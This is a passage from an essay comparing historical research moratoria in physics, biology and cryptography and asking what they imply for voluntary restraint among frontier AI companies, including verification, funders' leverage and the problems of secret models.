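Since then the argument has mostly been about where to stop on the way to a whole mirror cell. At meetings in 2025, some researchers wanted to rule out building a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, because it would remove one of the biggest obstacles to making such a cell. Others wanted one for making drugs. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, has argued against restricting this kind of research so early. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life, but it cannot enforce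 one.

No laboratory appears to have announced a mirror bacterium by late 2026. This is little evidence that the restraint is working, since the scientists estimated that nobody could have made one by now. The restraint won't really be tested until the work gets easier.

### Which conditions went with success

The table separates the two attempts in nuclear physics and the two pauses in flu research, because conditions changed between them.

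| Case | Participants | Commercial value | Line | How a breach would show | Funder's power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Possible nuclear power | Unclear at first | Publication | None used | Collapsed in weeks |
| Fission, 1940–42 | American laboratories | Same, but war came first | Reviewers judged each paper | Publication | Little until the government took over | Held until official secrecy replaced it |
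| Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | Dozens of laboratories, later hundreds | Low at first, then rising | Two kinds of experiment, later detailed rules | Publication, colleagues | Strong from 1976 | Pause held, rules mostly held |
| Cryptography, 1977–81 | A few dozen researchers | Rising | Unclear | Publication | Some, through grants | Partial cooperation |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 signatories | Low | One virus, one property | Publication | Strong, through US grants | Held for a year |
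| Bird flu, 2014–17 | Federally funded laboratories | Low | Disputed in places | Grant reports, publication | Very strong | Held for three years |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Few laboratories | Low for cells, higher for molecules | Clear for cells, disputed for earlier steps | Publication | Potentially strong | Untested |

Having few participants did not guarantee success. Very few laboratories could do the crucial fission experiments in 1939, yet one refusal was enough to ruin the plan, while the recombinant DNA pause held across many more laboratories. A larger group still makes agreement less likely when everyone has to join. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 59% for five laboratories and 12% for 20. In practice, the decisions affect one another. Joliot refused partly because he expected others to publish, so a commitment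 from Fermi or another leading physicist in America might have persuaded him.

Differences in commercial value fit the outcomes better. Restraint held most easily where nobody expected to make much money soon, and it came under strain with nuclear power, insulin and commercial codes. Berg drew this lesson in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, where he urged scientists at public institutions to discuss regulation with the public early, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

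Clear limits helped researchers know what they had promised. Berg's letter described two kinds of experiment, and the flu researchers named one virus and one property. Cryptographers had no such limit, and the NSA could not always explain its objections without revealing secrets. Trusted reviewers can partly make up for a vague limit. Breit's committee managed without a precise one because physicists trusted him and his reviewers to judge each paper.

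Breaches were visible in all these cases mainly because academic scientists need to publish. A scientist who secretly breaks a moratorium can't claim credit for the result without revealing the breach, which may explain why the pauses of 1974 and 2012 needed no inspectors. This protection has limits, since the insulin team could report the approved repeat of its experiment without saying much about the first attempt.

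Researchers paused in 1974 even though NIH had no rules to enforce, so a short pause did not require a funder with the power to punish. That power seems to have mattered much more for longer restraint, as the difference between the two flu pauses suggests. Similarly, the nuclear industry's INPO had a regulator behind it, while the chemical industry's Responsible Care did not.

Five cases can't show which condition matters most, partly because several usually occurred together. Flu research had a clear line, little commercial value and a dominant funder, so it is hard to credit its success to any one of them. These are also famous cases, and scientists may have failed to agree in many others that went unnoticed. The comparison between 1939 and 1940 is the most useful, because the field and many of the people were the same. By 1940, war had made the danger seem real, Breit had given editors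 a single place to send papers, and the French group, which had refused to hold back in 1939, was no longer publishing.

### Where AI companies differ

Very few AI companies can train a frontier model, and their leaders know one another and can negotiate directly. This gives them an advantage over most of these scientists, but their position is otherwise worse.

The most important difference from earlier scientific pauses is that an AI company can profit from a breach without revealing it. It can use a secret model in its own research while selling a product that stays within the limit, whereas a biologist gained almost nothing from a secret experiment. Checking compliance therefore requires access inside the company, which was rarely necessary for scientific pauses.

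Breit could also compensate physicists at almost no cost, by promising to print their papers later with the original date. A similar promise can't compensate a company that loses customers while it waits. Suppose Northgate finishes a model in January and agrees to hold it back until July. A certificate dated January would prove that it had the model first, but its customers would still have spent six months with a competitor. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who lost out by not publishing, but a comparable payment to Northgate might be billions of dollars.

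AI developers also have no single funder comparable to NIH. Anthropic, for example, earns too little from government contracts for officials to achieve much by withdrawing them. Investors could demand restraint, but most want growth. Companies that sell chips or rent out computing power have more leverage, but they would lose sales by using it. A government could impose legal penalties instead, but then the limit would no longer be voluntary.

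The line is also harder to draw for AI. Biologists could name the virus and the property they meant, but AI developers would have to agree on a measure of general ability, and they have not agreed on whether to use perplexity or tests of particular skills. The closest parallel is probably the argument over mirror ribosomes, where researchers agree about the final danger but disagree about which useful intermediate step brings it too close.

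Scientists also did not compete to sell products to the public, so they had little reason to fear an antitrust suit when they jointly stopped work.

### Pausing in the open and keeping secrets

The biologists announced their pause publicly, so anyone could read what they had promised not to do, criticize it and watch for breaches. This brought them unwelcome attention, since the 1974 letter helped start the debate that led to the bills in Congress. But being open also let them show officials what they were doing about the danger, and let critics challenge the terms on which work would resume.

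The physicists of 1940, by contrast, kept working and hid their results, which gave their own country an advantage over its enemies. In the terms used for AI companies, this was concealment without restraint. The secrecy worked for a while because Germany had made a mistake and because most physicists on the same side wanted to keep the secret. It could not have made the research safer, and Flerov took the silence as a clue.

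Even so, the physicists involved their own government. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted it to the danger in 1939, and Szilard repeatedly asked officials to help organize the secrecy. The cryptographers, by contrast, wanted to publish, while the government wanted them to keep quiet. None of the five cases involved researchers agreeing among themselves to hide a dangerous capability from officials to avoid regulation, so the cases offer developers no precedent for making such an agreement last.

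The cases also give some reason to doubt that officials would welcome such secrecy once they learned of it. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and ultimately weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). That was an argument against the government hiding science from foreigners. A government that discovered its own companies had been hiding dangerous models from it would have a more immediate reason to object, and far stronger powers to respond than a grant committee has.
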